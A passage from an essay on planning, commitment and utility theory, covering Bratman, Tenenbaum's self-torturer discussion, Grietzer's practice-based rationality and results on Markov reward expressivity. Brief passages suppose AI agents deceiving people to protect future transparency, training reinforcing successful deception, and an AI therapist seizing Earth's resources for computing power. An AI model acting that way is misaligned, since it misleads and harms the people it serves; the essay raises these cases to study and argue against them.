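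An agent that always obeyed its filter would miss emergencies and bargains, so the design includes an override that makes the agent consider blocked options if they are promising enough. Bratman and colleagues use Rosie, an imaginary repair robot, to illustrate how hard it is to set the override. Rosie arrives with a new display tube to replace one it believes has burned out.

| What Rosie finds | Does it reconsider? | Does that pay? |
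|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast off | Yes | Yes, adjusting it is far cheaper than a new tube |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Yes | No, deciding takes more than the repair saves |
| The old tube is repairable but near the end of its life | Yes | No, Rosie thinks it over and keeps the plan |
| There is a spare tube, worse than the one it brought | No | Yes |
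| There is a slightly better spare, and comparing them is easy | No | No |
| There is a slightly better spare, but comparing them would displace important work | No | Yes |

No setting of the override avoids every bad case. A more sensitive override wastes time on deliberation, and a less sensitive one misses improvements. Bratman and colleagues add that a perfect override would make deliberation pointless, because if it let an option through only when the robot would be right to switch, the robot could switch without deliberating.

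### What a utility function can represent

If agents with plans behave systematically, perhaps a utility function can describe them. In *Commitment-Based Decision Making for Bounded Agents*, Olivier Roy tried to find out by adding plans to a standard version of decision theory, in which an agent chooses between lotteries over outcomes.

Roy treats an intention as a set of outcomes, any of which would satisfy it. A plan is a collection of such sets, and a consistent plan has a core, the outcomes that satisfy all its intentions together. For Bratman's trip the core might contain "home on Sunday by cab" and "home on Sunday by bus", but not "stranded until Monday". Roy then ranks options by how likely they are to produce an outcome in the core, and proves a representation theorem. Under certain conditions, this ranking is the same as maximising the expected value of a simple utility function:

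u(x) = 1 if outcome x is in the core of the plan, and 0 if it is not

The expected value of an option is then the probability that the plan succeeds. Suppose the cab gets Bratman to his flight 95 percent of the time and the bus 85 percent of the time. The plan-based ranking puts the cab first, but his ordinary preferences may put the bus first. If getting home on Sunday is worth 10 by bus and 8 by cab, because the cab costs more, and being stranded is worth 0, the bus has an expected utility of 8.5 and the cab 7.6.

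So the theorem does provide a utility function for commitment, but a very limited one. It depends on a plan that the agent already has, and it can't distinguish a good way of carrying out the plan from a bad one with the same chance of success. Roy calls it "coarse-grained". He also doubts that all agents' plans for different circumstances fit together as the theorem requires. The proof assumes that any two options can be ranked, which can fail when the agent is unsure about the circumstances. Roy counts one option as at least as good as another only if it is at least as likely to succeed in every possible state of the world. If the cab is more reliable in sunshine and the bus in snow, neither is ranked at least as good as the other, and no utility function can reproduce such an incomplete ranking.

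Roy's model of the filter is closer to what Bratman had in mind. The agent first discards every option with too low a chance of satisfying the plan, then follows its ordinary preferences. With a minimum chance of 80 percent, the cab and the bus both remain and Bratman takes the bus, but with a minimum of 90 percent only the cab remains. Removing options breaks one of the assumptions behind the usual proof that a utility function exists, and Roy has a replacement only for special cases. One could instead keep the discarded options and rank them equally last. Roy rejects this because the agent would again be choosing from the full set, which the filter was meant to shrink.

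A utility function can therefore describe what a committed agent pursues more easily than how the commitment narrows the agent's attention. Whether a modeller can solve this problem by including the commitment in the state is a question for the flat view.

### When to reopen a decision

Davidson compared an intention to an interim report. It gives a person's judgement on present information, and if that information turns out to be wrong, there is no general reason to stick to the intention. Bratman thinks this overlooks the work of reconsidering. People have usually made other plans that depend on the first one, so anyone who reconsiders it has to check those as well.

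People must reconsider an intention if they learn that they can't carry it out, but they need not if they learn of another reason in favour of it. Bratman is interested in the cases between these two. Suppose a person has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert, and on the way there discovers that a string quartet is playing nearby. If they stopped to think, they would prefer the quartet. But if the quartet is better by 2 units of whatever they care about, and they would lose 3 units by working out the change of plan, they would do best to carry on to the theatre. If it is better by 10, they should reconsider.

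People can't do this sum every time, because doing it is itself a kind of deliberation and, unlike the agent that Sutton and colleagues tested, they have no stored values to look up. They rely on habits instead. For Bratman, a habit of reconsidering is reasonable if its expected long-run effect on getting what the person rationally wants is good enough, and keeping a particular intention is reasonable if it results from a reasonable habit. Someone can therefore reasonably carry out a plan that they would reasonably have dropped if they had stopped to think about it.

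The habits also affect how far others can rely on a person, and how far that person can rely on themselves. If a friend rarely cancels lunch, it is worth going out of one's way to meet them. Someone who knows that they don't drop projects at the first excuse has more reason to put up with the dull early months of writing a book.

### Rule-worship and the toxin

The two levels are open to an objection that J. J. C. Smart made against a theory in ethics. Suppose a person keeps promises because a rule of keeping them has good consequences, and then finds a case in which breaking a promise would clearly be better. Smart called keeping it anyway "superstitious rule-worship". Someone who sticks to an outdated plan because sticking to plans is a useful habit seems to make the same mistake.

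Bratman responds by limiting the habits to cases where it isn't obvious to someone that they would do better to reconsider, even after allowing for the drawbacks of doing so. When it is obvious, they must reconsider, unless they have a special reason to distrust their own judgement. This meets the objection, but the answer now depends heavily on what counts as obvious, and a person who looks hard for better alternatives will find more obvious cases than one who doesn't look.

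The philosopher Edward McClennen thinks Bratman should not have drawn this limit, and argues from a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make them ill but do no lasting harm. In McClennen's version, a machine also tests whether they are capable of going through with it. If they pass, they get the money in the morning, so by the afternoon they have no reason to drink. A rational person can foresee this at midnight, so they can't form the intention, and they don't get the money.

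McClennen recommends being a resolute chooser, who intends to drink and then drinks. This policy earns the money, and McClennen argues that it solves a problem of coordination between a person's earlier and later selves, which was one of Bratman's own reasons for having intentions. Bratman replies that by the afternoon drinking would obviously be silly, so on his account the person should reconsider. He is right that drinking would be silly by then, but people who follow his account don't get the million dollars. The puzzle shows that the best habits to have can require acts that are not the best ones to perform, and McClennen gives priority to the habits while Bratman gives priority to the acts.

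Bratman suggests that McClennen's answer may suit machines. An engineer can install whatever rule for reconsidering works best in the long run without worrying that the machine will find the rule unjustified in a particular case. This holds only for machines that don't evaluate whether their rules are justified, since a machine that could work out why it had been given the rule would face the same problem as a person.

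### Cheap tests for reconsidering

Engineers still have to specify the rule. Many of their experiments use Tileworld, a grid on which an agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes while new holes keep appearing. Cariani describes an early version by Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette in which the agent reconsiders if a new hole is worth more than the current one by some fixed margin. When it does deliberate, it can use a fuller estimate:

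value of a hole = points / (distance to the hole + 2 × total distance from the hole to the tiles it needs)

Suppose the agent is heading for a hole worth 10 points, four steps away, and the tile it needs is three steps from the hole. The estimate is 10 / (4 + 6) = 1. A new hole then appears, worth 12 points but ten steps away, with its tile seven steps from the hole, so its estimate is 12 / (10 + 14) = 0.5. If the margin is 1 point, the agent stops to think because the new hole is worth 2 points more, then carries on as before because its current hole has the higher estimate.

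In another set of simulations, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff varied how often the agent reconsidered. When the world changed slowly, agents that finished each task before reconsidering did better, because they wasted less time. When it changed very fast, agents that reconsidered at every time step did best. So the right amount of stability depends on how fast the world changes, even for one kind of agent with one kind of goal.

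A rule about points works only in Tileworld. The obvious generalisation is to reconsider when a new option is better overall by some margin, but Cariani points out that working out how good an option is overall is exactly what deliberation is for. Cariani proposes looking instead at separate factors that feed into the agent's preferences and that it already knows or can estimate cheaply. The agent should reconsider if, for at least one such factor *i*:

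dᵢ(new option) − dᵢ(current plan) > τᵢ

Here dᵢ gives an option's score on factor *i*, and τᵢ is the threshold for that factor. A traveller with a ticket for Sunday might reopen the decision for a fare that is $200 lower or an arrival three hours earlier, without first working out how much an earlier arrival is worth in money. The new option must also answer the same question as the current plan, such as which flight to take, so a cheap flight is an alternative to the booked flight but not to the plan to see a friend.

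The rule is general and takes little computation, but checking factors one at a time can pick the wrong options to consider. With thresholds of 3 points and 4 steps, an agent heading for a hole worth 5 points that is 10 steps away would ignore a hole worth 7 points at 7 steps, which is better in both respects, but stop to consider one worth 9 points at 60 steps. Cariani accepts that any such quick test will predict deliberation imperfectly. The case for this one rests on its design for now, and Cariani calls for simulations to compare it with its rivals.

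Cariani also suggests that an agent might keep a rough model of its own preferences just for deciding when to reconsider. If people do this, what prompts them to reconsider may be a poor guide to what they would choose after doing so.

All these accounts assume that a plan lasts until someone reconsiders it. Makowski objects that people in unstable surroundings often abandon intentions without reconsidering them, and argues that plans should be flexible as well as stable. *Beyond Deliberation* (2026), a conference abstract, describes someone who chose a career and months later finds that it no longer motivates her, although she has learned nothing decisive and has not reconsidered the choice. It proposes that this happens because the intention was stored in memory, where its emotional tone and expected value can shift and its details fade. An intention to hold one particular job may become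 an intention to have that sort of career, so the filter no longer excludes a job elsewhere. This explanation extends general findings about memory to intentions, and would need testing on intentions directly.

### Choosing ends and means together

*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, another conference paper from 2026, challenges the order of events in Bratman's theory. It attributes to him the claims that people form an intention before they plan, that this concludes deliberation, and that they then switch from thinking about ends to thinking about means. The paper argues from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward, that planning means simulating future decisions in a model of the environment. On this account, an agent has to simulate the steps that lead to an end to find out how good that end is, so it selects ends and means at the same time.

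The evidence comes from two-stage tasks. Suppose pressing the left button leads to room X 70 percent of the time and to room Y otherwise, while the right button does the reverse. If X pays 10 and Y pays nothing, the left button is worth 7 on average and the right button is worth 3. If the payoffs then swap, someone who simulates both stages should switch to the right button straight away. In experiments of this general kind, people's first choices often depend on the later payoffs and the chances of reaching them.

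This is a good argument against a strict sequence in which people fix an end and only then ask how to reach it. The neuroscientist would be foolish to choose a project without considering whether she could carry it out. But Bratman's theory requires only that people settle some questions before others and let the settled ones limit what they consider next. He himself says that anyone reconsidering a plan must be prepared to work out how to achieve the alternatives.

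The paper tries to cover large and small decisions by including options in the simulation, so that getting a drink and choosing the angle of the arm belong to one process. But an option already contains a policy for every situation in which it can run. When Bratman decides on Friday to fly home on Sunday, he expects to work out later how to reach the airport and does not yet have a policy for it.

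Simulation doesn't replace the filter either. As *Beyond Deliberation* points out, a filter can remove an option before the person works out its value, even one they would have valued highly. A process that selects purely by value has to evaluate the option first. The two-stage tasks can't show which process people use, because each round starts afresh and nobody has a plan under way that a new option could disrupt. A better test is to let people start towards one goal and then make another more valuable, as Cheng and colleagues did in their navigation experiments.

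## The view that ongoing activities, not outcomes, are what people value

Bratman explains the neuroscientist's typing by her intention, a state of mind. But if asked why she was typing, she would probably name another action: "I'm writing the methods paragraph." In *Life and Action* (2008), the philosopher Michael Thompson accepts such answers as they stand and argues that, at the most basic level, an action is explained by a larger action the person is already engaged in.

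### Breaking eggs to make an omelette

Thompson's standard example of a naive explanation is "I'm breaking those eggs because I'm making an omelette," which explains one action by another (Speaks 2009, *Naive and sophisticated action theories*). A sophisticated explanation cites a state of mind, as in "I'm flipping the switch because I want to turn on the light." Thompson thinks the naive explanation is more basic, whereas many philosophers would say that the omelette explains the broken eggs only because the cook wants an omelette.

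Thompson's argument starts from grammar. "I was walking to school" can be true of someone who never got there, while "I walked to school" can't. According to Hurley's (2009) review of *Life and Action*, Thompson holds that when one action explains another, the explaining action is always unfinished in this way, and that wanting, intending and trying also describe something unfinished. Someone who wants to turn on the light has the same relation to having turned it on as someone halfway through doing so. On this account, a want is more like an early stage of the action than a separate cause of it.

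Hurley admires Thompson's theory but thinks it leaves open what makes an action worth doing. Making an omelette gives the cook a reason to break eggs only if there is some reason to make an omelette, and citing a larger action, such as making breakfast, raises the same question again. A utility theorist can accept all these explanations and add that the series of actions is worth starting because the cook likes omelettes. An observer can use Thompson's account to look for the larger action under way, but not to learn why that action is worth doing.

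### Actions with gaps and ends without edges

Sergio Tenenbaum's book *Rational Powers in Action* challenges utility more directly, because it builds a theory of rational choice on actions that take time. Decision theory starts from preferences at a moment and ends with a choice, whereas his theory starts and ends with actions (Tenenbaum, 2023, *Precis of rational powers in action*). For example, someone reasons from "I am making a cake" to "I am making the batter". The main requirement is to take sufficient means to whatever one is doing, so people shouldn't pursue ends they can't achieve together.

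Baking is also what Tenenbaum calls a "gappy" action. The baker turns on the oven, whips the eggs, listens to the radio for a minute and measures the flour. Listening to the radio is not a means to making the cake, but baking still limits what the baker can do in the gaps. The baker can't listen for so long that the eggs collapse, or go off to help a friend move house.

On a subway ride to work, Tenenbaum spaces out until his stop. At every moment he could have graded a paper, read a book or moved to a slightly better seat. Decision theory implies that he risked falling short of ideal rationality each time he failed to consider these options. On the shortcut view, this failure is excusable because nobody has the computing power to compare everything. Tenenbaum thinks he did nothing that needs excusing, because he was going to work and he got there.

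His reason is that most ends leave open what counts as achieving them. He wants to read novels and do his job, but these ends don't determine whether a life with 3,182 novels and barely adequate work is better than one with 3,181 novels and slightly better work. The baker has the same difficulty with the radio. One more millisecond of listening never ruins the cake, so a baker who prefers the radio to whisking seems to have reason to keep listening. The same is true a millisecond later, and a baker who keeps reasoning this way will never bake the cake.

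Tenenbaum concludes that the baker must have permission to stop listening while still preferring to listen. To be rational, the baker must use this permission at some point, but doesn't have to use it at any particular moment. A baker who never uses it makes no mistake at any single moment but has still gone wrong over the whole afternoon, so checking each step separately would not reveal the failure. Because there is no best combination of cake and radio, even a baker with unlimited computing power would have to settle for a good enough cake.

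Tenenbaum thinks this makes Bratman's intentions about the future unnecessary, since whichever of Bratman's demands on plans are sound already apply to anyone in the middle of an action. Brunero, in *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence*, objects that people can be irrational about an intention before they start to act on it. Suppose the neuroscientist intends to apply for next year's grant and knows she must register first, but does not intend to register. She is being irrational, but Tenenbaum's principle doesn't apply because she hasn't started to act. Tenenbaum could reply that she is already applying in a loose sense. Anscombe's view that there is no sharp line between doing something and being about to do it would support this reply, but "action" would then cover much of what Bratman means by "intention".

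### The self-torturer

Tenenbaum's sharpest case against maximising comes from Quinn's (1990) *The puzzle of the self-torturer*. Someone wears a device that gives her a constant electric shock, controlled by a dial that runs from 0 (off) to 1,000 (agony). Once a week she may turn the dial up by one setting and collect $10,000, but she can never turn it down. She can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each week she takes the money. After 1,000 weeks she has $10 million and would gladly give it all back to be rid of the pain.

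No utility function fits these preferences. She ranks setting 1 above 0, 2 above 1, and so on up to 1,000 above 999, so the function would have to rise at every step. But she also ranks 0 above 1,000, so it would have to end lower than it began.

Bratman's solution is that the self-torturer should plan in advance to stop at, say, setting 25 and then do so, because if she abandons the plan she can expect to keep turning the dial to the last setting and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, ask why a rational person should expect that. She could turn the dial once more and stop at 26, which would leave her richer without noticeably more pain.

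On one account, the self-torturer has two vague projects: to live relatively free of pain and to make enough money. The first permits her to refuse an offer, and the second rules out refusing them all. She is rational if she stops at a point where she completes both projects acceptably. In *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, Portmore also argues that taking another turn may not be what she ought to do, even when it would satisfy her preferences better than stopping.

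White (2017) considers both the plan-based solutions and Tenenbaum and Raffman's solution incomplete. Tenenbaum and Raffman's solution gives the self-torturer little help in deciding when to stop. They compare her to someone who surfs the web during a break from writing a memo and stops with enough time left to finish it. Many people don't stop in time, and Tenenbaum accepts that they often need stricter policies, such as writing 2,000 words a week, which look a lot like Bratman's plans.

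If the standard theory is right, there must be a last setting at which the self-torturer may stop, and turning the dial again from there would be a mistake. Tenenbaum and Raffman test this with a single offer to Barry, who has chronic back pain. Suppose his pain is exactly as bad as the shock at that last setting. Researchers offer him $100,000 for one injection that will make it worse by an amount he can't feel. It seems fine for him to accept, but the theory implies that accepting would be a mistake, just like the self-torturer's next turn of the dial.

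In the blog post *Rational Powers in Action III*, Tenenbaum notes that the comparison assumes Barry and the self-torturer are equally wealthy. In his version, the self-torturer receives $100,000 for each turn, so at setting 25 she already has $2.5 million, and another payment may mean less to her than to Barry. People who judge that Barry should accept have probably not imagined him as already a multimillionaire.

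### Whether there is a best place to stop

Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, defends utility using a version of the self-torturer puzzle in which the pain increases slightly with each step. Each setting brings money worth 5 units, and the pain at setting n is about 1.33ⁿ units.

| Setting | Value of the money | Badness of the pain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
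| 9 | 45 | 13.0 | 32.0 |
| 10 | 50 | 17.3 | 32.7 |
| 11 | 55 | 23.0 | 32.0 |
| 16 | 80 | 95.9 | −15.9 |

The tenth turn adds 5 units of money and 4.3 of pain. The eleventh adds 5 of money and 5.7 of pain, so she should stop after the tenth. By the sixteenth, she is worse off than if she had never started.

Real preferences are less exact, but Elson argues that this only makes the stopping point vague. The puzzle then resembles the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to turn it into something else, but removing enough grains one at a time does. Most philosophers conclude that one of the steps makes the difference, though which one may be unknowable or indeterminate. Similarly, one more turn of the dial is not always worth it.

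Elson's self-torturer may stop anywhere in the blurred region, which is close to what Tenenbaum advises. But the two accounts support different inferences about her preferences from her behaviour. If she stops at 10, Elson's model implies that she valued stopping and taking the next turn about equally. On Tenenbaum's account, she may have clearly preferred the next turn and stopped anyway, so an observer who inferred from her refusal how much money would compensate for her pain would get the amount wrong.

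Elson doesn't solve the original version, in which the steps are too small to feel, and thinks it is a problem for any view. If pain is bad only because of how it feels, it is hard to justify turning down money to avoid a step too small to feel.

The blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) questions whether projects are vague. It argues that it would be strange for a writer to aim at some vague level of sufficiency, and that goals that look vague are really matters of degree. Tenenbaum partly agrees. He accepts that someone building a house should choose bricks over straw if nothing else is at stake, and that someone choosing between two hikes should take the one that is better in every way they care about. But he thinks these rankings are local and don't combine into one ranking that determines how much better a book has to be to make up for a slower marathon.

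### More than preferences that go in a circle

Tenenbaum and Raffman think the puzzle shows more than that sensible people can have circular preferences, which some philosophers accept anyway. If the self-torturer had to pick one setting out of all 1,001 in a single choice, she would never pick the last, so she has an attitude to the whole series that her step-by-step preferences leave out. They also imagine a self-torturer with amnesia, who believes at every setting that the pain comes from an accident and that no further offers will follow. Taking the money each time seems reasonable for him, but not for the original self-torturer, who remembers her earlier choices.

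Tenenbaum and Raffman also describe a case that uses small risks instead of small pains. Suppose every cigarette has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing cancer, regardless of how many came before it. Smoking 20 a day for 40 years then carries a total risk of about 95 percent. Since each cigarette offers the same pleasure at the same risk, they say that a utility maximiser with stable preferences must smoke either all of them or none. Smoking a few and then quitting seems more sensible than either.

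A defender of utility can reasonably reply that a utility function can represent the smoker in this example if the model includes how many cigarettes she has already smoked. She believes that no number of cigarettes could make up for cancer. If every cigarette added the same amount to the value of her life, enough of them would outweigh the cancer, so later ones must add less, however pleasant each one is. Eventually the risk is greater than what the next one adds.

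The self-torturer puzzle gives some reason to think that people judge a choice by its place in a series, a claim that goes beyond saying their preferences are intransitive. It doesn't show that they value activities above outcomes. The self-torturer cares only about money and pain, and Tenenbaum's baker may just want a cake.

### Practices and their own rewards

In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre argues that some activities offer rewards that people can get only by taking part in them or in something similar. He calls these rewards internal goods. His example is a child who learns chess because an adult pays in sweets, with extra for winning. As long as the child plays only for sweets, the child has a good reason to cheat. But the child may come to enjoy what chess itself offers, such as a certain kind of analytical skill, and winning by cheating provides none of that. MacIntyre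 calls chess a practice, meaning an established cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence.

Money and fame are external goods. The neuroscientist could win a prize by inventing her data, but she wouldn't have found out how memory works.

Peli Grietzer's essay *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026) develops this view into an account of rational action and argues that rational people don't have goals. Grietzer defines a practice as a network of actions, dispositions to act, standards for judging actions, and resources. Actions that score well by a practice's standards tend to bring about more such actions, as when good mathematics leads to more good mathematics. People devoted to a practice try to promote it by doing it well, or in Grietzer's phrase, to "promote x x-ingly".

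Promoting science scientifically limits the means scientists use. They try to influence the future of science by doing good work, and let the scientific community select which work lasts. Scientists who cared only about spreading what they believed to be true would have reason to use propaganda, bribery and fraud whenever these worked better than publishing research. Grietzer thinks the scientific approach is safer, because no individual can foresee the best future for a whole field.

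The approach depends on good work also being an effective way to promote the practice. Grietzer thinks this is normally true of mathematics, but imagines an exception in which a billionaire promises the field $100 billion if a leading mathematician does some long division by hand.

### Splitting mathematics into values and beliefs

Grietzer's main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, who wrote that the best mathematics is part of a larger story that leads to more good mathematics of many kinds. A defender of utility functions can split Tao's view into a utility function over mathematical achievements and beliefs about which achievements lead to others. Grietzer concedes that this split may be possible after the fact, but calls it "artificial and misleading".

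Suppose a mathematician can prove theorem A or theorem B. A is worth 10 in itself and would lead to two further results worth 5 each, while B is worth 12 and would lead to no further results. The totals are 20 and 12, so she works on A. If she then learns that A's further results are false, A's total falls to 10 and she switches to B. Dividing a theorem's value into its worth in itself and the worth of what it leads to works well here. It also separates what she values from what she expects, which helps anyone trying to predict her choices.

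Fraud is harder to handle. If a faked proof worth nothing would attract people who went on to produce results worth 25, the same function ranks faking the proof highest. A modeller can add a large penalty for fakery, but the function then scores how the mathematician works as well as what mathematics gets done.

Grietzer doesn't deny that this is possible, and says in the notes that one can rewrite any policy as a utility function. Grietzer argues against a narrower kind of function that gives a future almost the same value whether or not the agent performs a particular act in it, if everything else stays the same.

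Grietzer even uses utility functions to describe devotion to a virtue such as honesty. The agent's utility is the sum of two scores, one for how honest its present action is and one for how honest it expects to be in future. Both scores are capped, and the cap on the second is lower. Suppose the caps are 10 and 3. A lie that would secure a lifetime of honesty scores 0 for the present and at most 3 for the future, while telling the truth scores 10 even if it secures nothing. But future honesty can still decide between two fairly honest answers, since one that scores 9 now and 3 for the future totals 12 and beats one that scores 10 and 1, which totals 11. A utility function can therefore represent at least this part of the structure.

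It is harder to model Tao's view that mathematicians should keep updating and debating what counts as good mathematics. A modeller could treat the right standard as something the mathematician is still learning, but Grietzer holds that how a practice develops partly defines its later standards. If so, there may be no fixed standard to learn.

A utility function over complete futures also covers comparisons that don't come up within a practice. For example, if Aristotle's work is the greatest in philosophy, a modeller who writes down the complete function has to decide whether it would be good to fill the universe with separate copies of ancient Greece, which someone trying to do good philosophy doesn't need to know. This suggests that the function contains more than the philosopher's values do, although it could still predict the philosopher's ordinary choices well.

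People might reconsider their values differently under the two accounts. If outcomes are what people value, someone who learns that freedom reliably makes people healthier and more comfortable might conclude that they had wanted freedom only as a means. Grietzer instead treats the discovery as evidence that freedom is worth valuing for itself. Similarly, defenders of quantum physics often mention the technology it made possible without meaning that the physics would otherwise be worthless. This is a plausible account of how people argue, though Grietzer supports it with examples, not a study.

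Consequentialists can reply that taking a value seriously means caring about whether one's actions promote it. An agent with Grietzer's two scores cares about this only up to a limit, so it will sometimes refuse to tell one lie even when that lie would prevent many of its own later lies. Grietzer wants AI agents to have this trait because an agent that maximised its future transparency might deceive people now to protect that transparency.

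Grietzer also argues that such agents would be stable, because success reinforces the behaviour that produced it. This is less convincing, since training can also reinforce successful deception. Grietzer recognises that reinforcement works only if the right actions also succeed and the training scores them well. It is an open question whether developers can arrange this.

### When two practices conflict

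Suppose the neuroscientist's daughter has a concert the evening before the grant deadline. The neuroscientist cares about both science and family life for their own sake, and she can't give both the attention they deserve that evening.

Tenenbaum describes a similar conflict in someone devoted to singing who then discovers marathon running. They try to do both at once, but the panting spoils the singing and the pauses to hit the right note spoil the training. Since they can't pursue both ends without limit, they have to change at least one. They could sing a lot and run decently, or run seriously and sing now and then, and Tenenbaum's theory doesn't favour either option. He argues that choosing by the strength of each desire would amount to hedonism, which is a theory of what is valuable, not of how to pursue it.

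Sometimes people have already set a priority. If Tenenbaum notices during a football match that his child is in distress, he leaves the match, because he has the further end of putting his children's welfare first. But the neuroscientist may not have set a priority between a concert and a deadline.

Some activities support other practices, as couples therapy supports a marriage. Grietzer asks what would stop an AI therapist on Mars from stripping the Earth for computing power to help one Martian couple, and proposes that virtues such as kindness and honesty apply to every practice. These virtues would rule out the therapist's plan. They would also stop the neuroscientist from lying to her daughter about why she was staying at work, but they don't determine where she should spend the evening.

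Practices can also be bad. Thompson treats a practice as a standard for the actions that belong to it, but Hurley objects that vicious practices set standards too. A gang of forgers may have high standards, and the money from good forgeries may pay for making better forgeries. The forgers can be condemned as dishonest, but that judgement comes from outside their practice.

A utility function would represent the neuroscientist's choice for the evening with two numbers. If the concert is worth 8 and the extra work is worth 6, she should go to the concert. But she may not have decided how to balance being a scientist with being a parent, and then the numbers would not describe anything she already wants. An observer who recorded her evenings for ten years could calculate the average rate at which she traded work for parenting. On the activity view, she may have been working out the balance during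 those years, and the rate would describe the result.

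## The view that flat models are enough

Defenders of utility have replied in much the same way to the shortcut, commitment and activity views. If behaviour depends on something the model leaves out, such as the history of a research project or a plan to fly home on Sunday, the modeller can add it to the state or the reward. The flat view generalises this reply, holding that people may well have commitments and undertakings, but that a model can represent them without having levels itself.

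### Adding the commitment to the state

Take the two-room floor again, with the coffee machine at C and the printer at P.

```
.  .  .  #  .  .  C
.  .  .  +  .  .  .
S  .  .  #  .  .  P
```

Suppose the neuroscientist decides before she stands up whether to go to the coffee machine or the printer. She walks through the doorway and, at the first square beyond it, goes up for coffee or down for the printer. One day she has just started up towards the coffee machine when she has to step back to that square to let a trolley pass. She then goes up again because she is still getting coffee.

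A policy that depends only on which square she is on can't reproduce this. It has to use the same odds every time she is on the turning square, and those odds are even if she visits the two machines equally often. After the trolley passes, the policy would send her to the printer half the time.

The remedy is to treat "on this square, getting coffee" and "on this square, going to the printer" as different states. That makes 19 × 2 = 38 states, plus one for sitting at her desk undecided, so a table with 39 lines describes everything she does. This is still a flat policy, but under it she continues to the coffee machine after an interruption.

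Zhang and Whiteson (2019), in *DAC*, proved that this works in general. They turned a problem with options into two ordinary MDPs, one for choosing options and one for choosing steps. In both, each state pairs an ordinary state with an option. Every course of behaviour in the original problem matches exactly one in each new MDP, with the same probability and the same total reward, so improving the policy in either MDP improves it in the original. They did this so that standard learning methods could train agents that use options. They also describe an earlier version by Levy and Shimkin, which uses a single MDP where every choice has three parts: whether to stop the current option, which option to follow, and which step to take. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) calls these state-option pairs the "augmented state space" and points out that they restore the Markov property.

 

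The number of states can grow quickly. If the neuroscientist gives up on an errand after 20 steps, the state must also include how many steps she has taken, which turns 38 states into 760. Sutton and colleagues had already noted that an option with a time limit depends on more than the current state. Partial plans add more states. If a plan has three open questions, and each can stay open or be settled in one of four ways, there are 5³ = 125 versions of the plan. With a copy of the floor for each version, the model has 2,375 states. The modeller also has to list all the possible commitments in advance, which is much harder for a career than for a choice between two machines.

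The hierarchy is also still present in the flat model. In Zhang and Whiteson's MDP for choosing steps, the transition probabilities include the rules for ending one option and starting another. If the neuroscientist changes her mind about coffee, the model treats the change as something that happens to her, like a door jamming. The enlarged state can represent such changes, but a modeller still needs an account of when people change their minds.

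### A utility function for any behaviour

The modeller also needs a reward. Suppose it is 20 for reaching whichever machine she picked, minus 1 for each step. This reward fits every step she takes after leaving her desk, including the second turn towards the coffee. But both machines are eight steps away, so picking either is worth 12, and the reward doesn't explain why she picked coffee.

The model also predicts badly in other situations. On a floor where the coffee machine is three steps away and the printer is ten, it predicts that she will pick coffee, because coffee scores 17 and the printer 10, but she will go to the printer if she needs a handout for a meeting in five minutes. If a colleague hands her a coffee on her way to the machine, the model predicts that she will keep walking, because the reward is for reaching the machine.

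The modeller could instead set the rewards to what the errands are worth to her, say 20 for coffee and 18 for the printout. These rewards explain why she picks coffee, but they no longer include any commitment. If the printout became worth 21 while she was on the turning square, the model would predict that she switches.

A more general argument uses utility functions over whole histories, meaning complete records of what happened and what the person did. Take any rule that specifies one action after every possible history, and define:

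u(history) = 1 if every action in it follows the rule, and 0 otherwise

Someone who follows the rule always gets 1, the highest possible score, so their behaviour maximises this function. The construction works for any such rule. No utility function over the dial settings fits the self-torturer's preferences, but one over histories fits her behaviour if she stops at setting 25, and another fits it if she goes on to 1,000.

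This is mathematically correct, and it refutes the claim that committed behaviour can't maximise anything. But because such a function exists for every possible behaviour, saying that someone maximises one doesn't rule out any behaviour. The modeller has to know the behaviour before writing down the function, so they can't use it to predict what the person will do when the rule is unknown. A useful utility function has to be simpler than the behaviour it describes, for example by giving coffee the same value on every floor.

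### Tasks that no reward for single steps can express

One way to keep the function simple is to require a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks a designer can give an agent using only such rewards. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of the paths an agent might take. For each kind, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

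Their simplest example is the task "always move the same direction" on a grid, where the state is the agent's position. The only acceptable policies are always going up, always going down, always going left and always going right. No Markov reward makes these four policies better than all the others. The task resembles a small commitment, since any direction will do as long as the agent sticks to it.

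Another of their examples requires an agent to take each of two actions in exactly one of two states. An everyday version shows why adding up a value for each action can't capture this. Suppose the neuroscientist has a meeting every morning and another every afternoon, and wants coffee at exactly one of them, but doesn't mind which. Let morning coffee add *a* to her total and afternoon coffee add *b*. She prefers one coffee to none, so *a* and *b* must both be above 0. But then two coffees add *a* + *b*, which is more than either adds alone, even though she wants only one.

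Adding "has had coffee today" to the state solves this. The modeller can then give a reward of 1 for the first coffee and −1 for the second, so one coffee totals 1 and none or two total 0. Abel and colleagues leave such remedies aside. They study Markov rewards partly because these are standard and partly because rewards that depend on history may be hard to learn, since the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length.

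Even when a reward produces acceptable behaviour, it may add preferences that the person doesn't have. Suppose the neuroscientist only wants to avoid two coffees, and is indifferent between one and none. If one coffee and none get the same total reward, *a* and *b* are both 0, so two coffees get the same total as well. A reward of −1 per coffee puts two coffees last, but it also ranks none above one. Abel and colleagues distinguish between making the acceptable policies better than the rest and also making them equally good. They found many cases in which a reward could do the first but not both.

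Such failures are common in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each condition they tested, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every condition, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward or show that none exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions for three more classes of task, including those with several objectives or attitudes to risk.

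The most important result for inferring preferences is Abel and colleagues' proof that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments without any single reward working in both. An observer who finds a reward that perfectly fits someone's behaviour at the office may therefore be unable to extend it to that person's home, even if the person is doing the same task in both places.

### Making coffee without schemas

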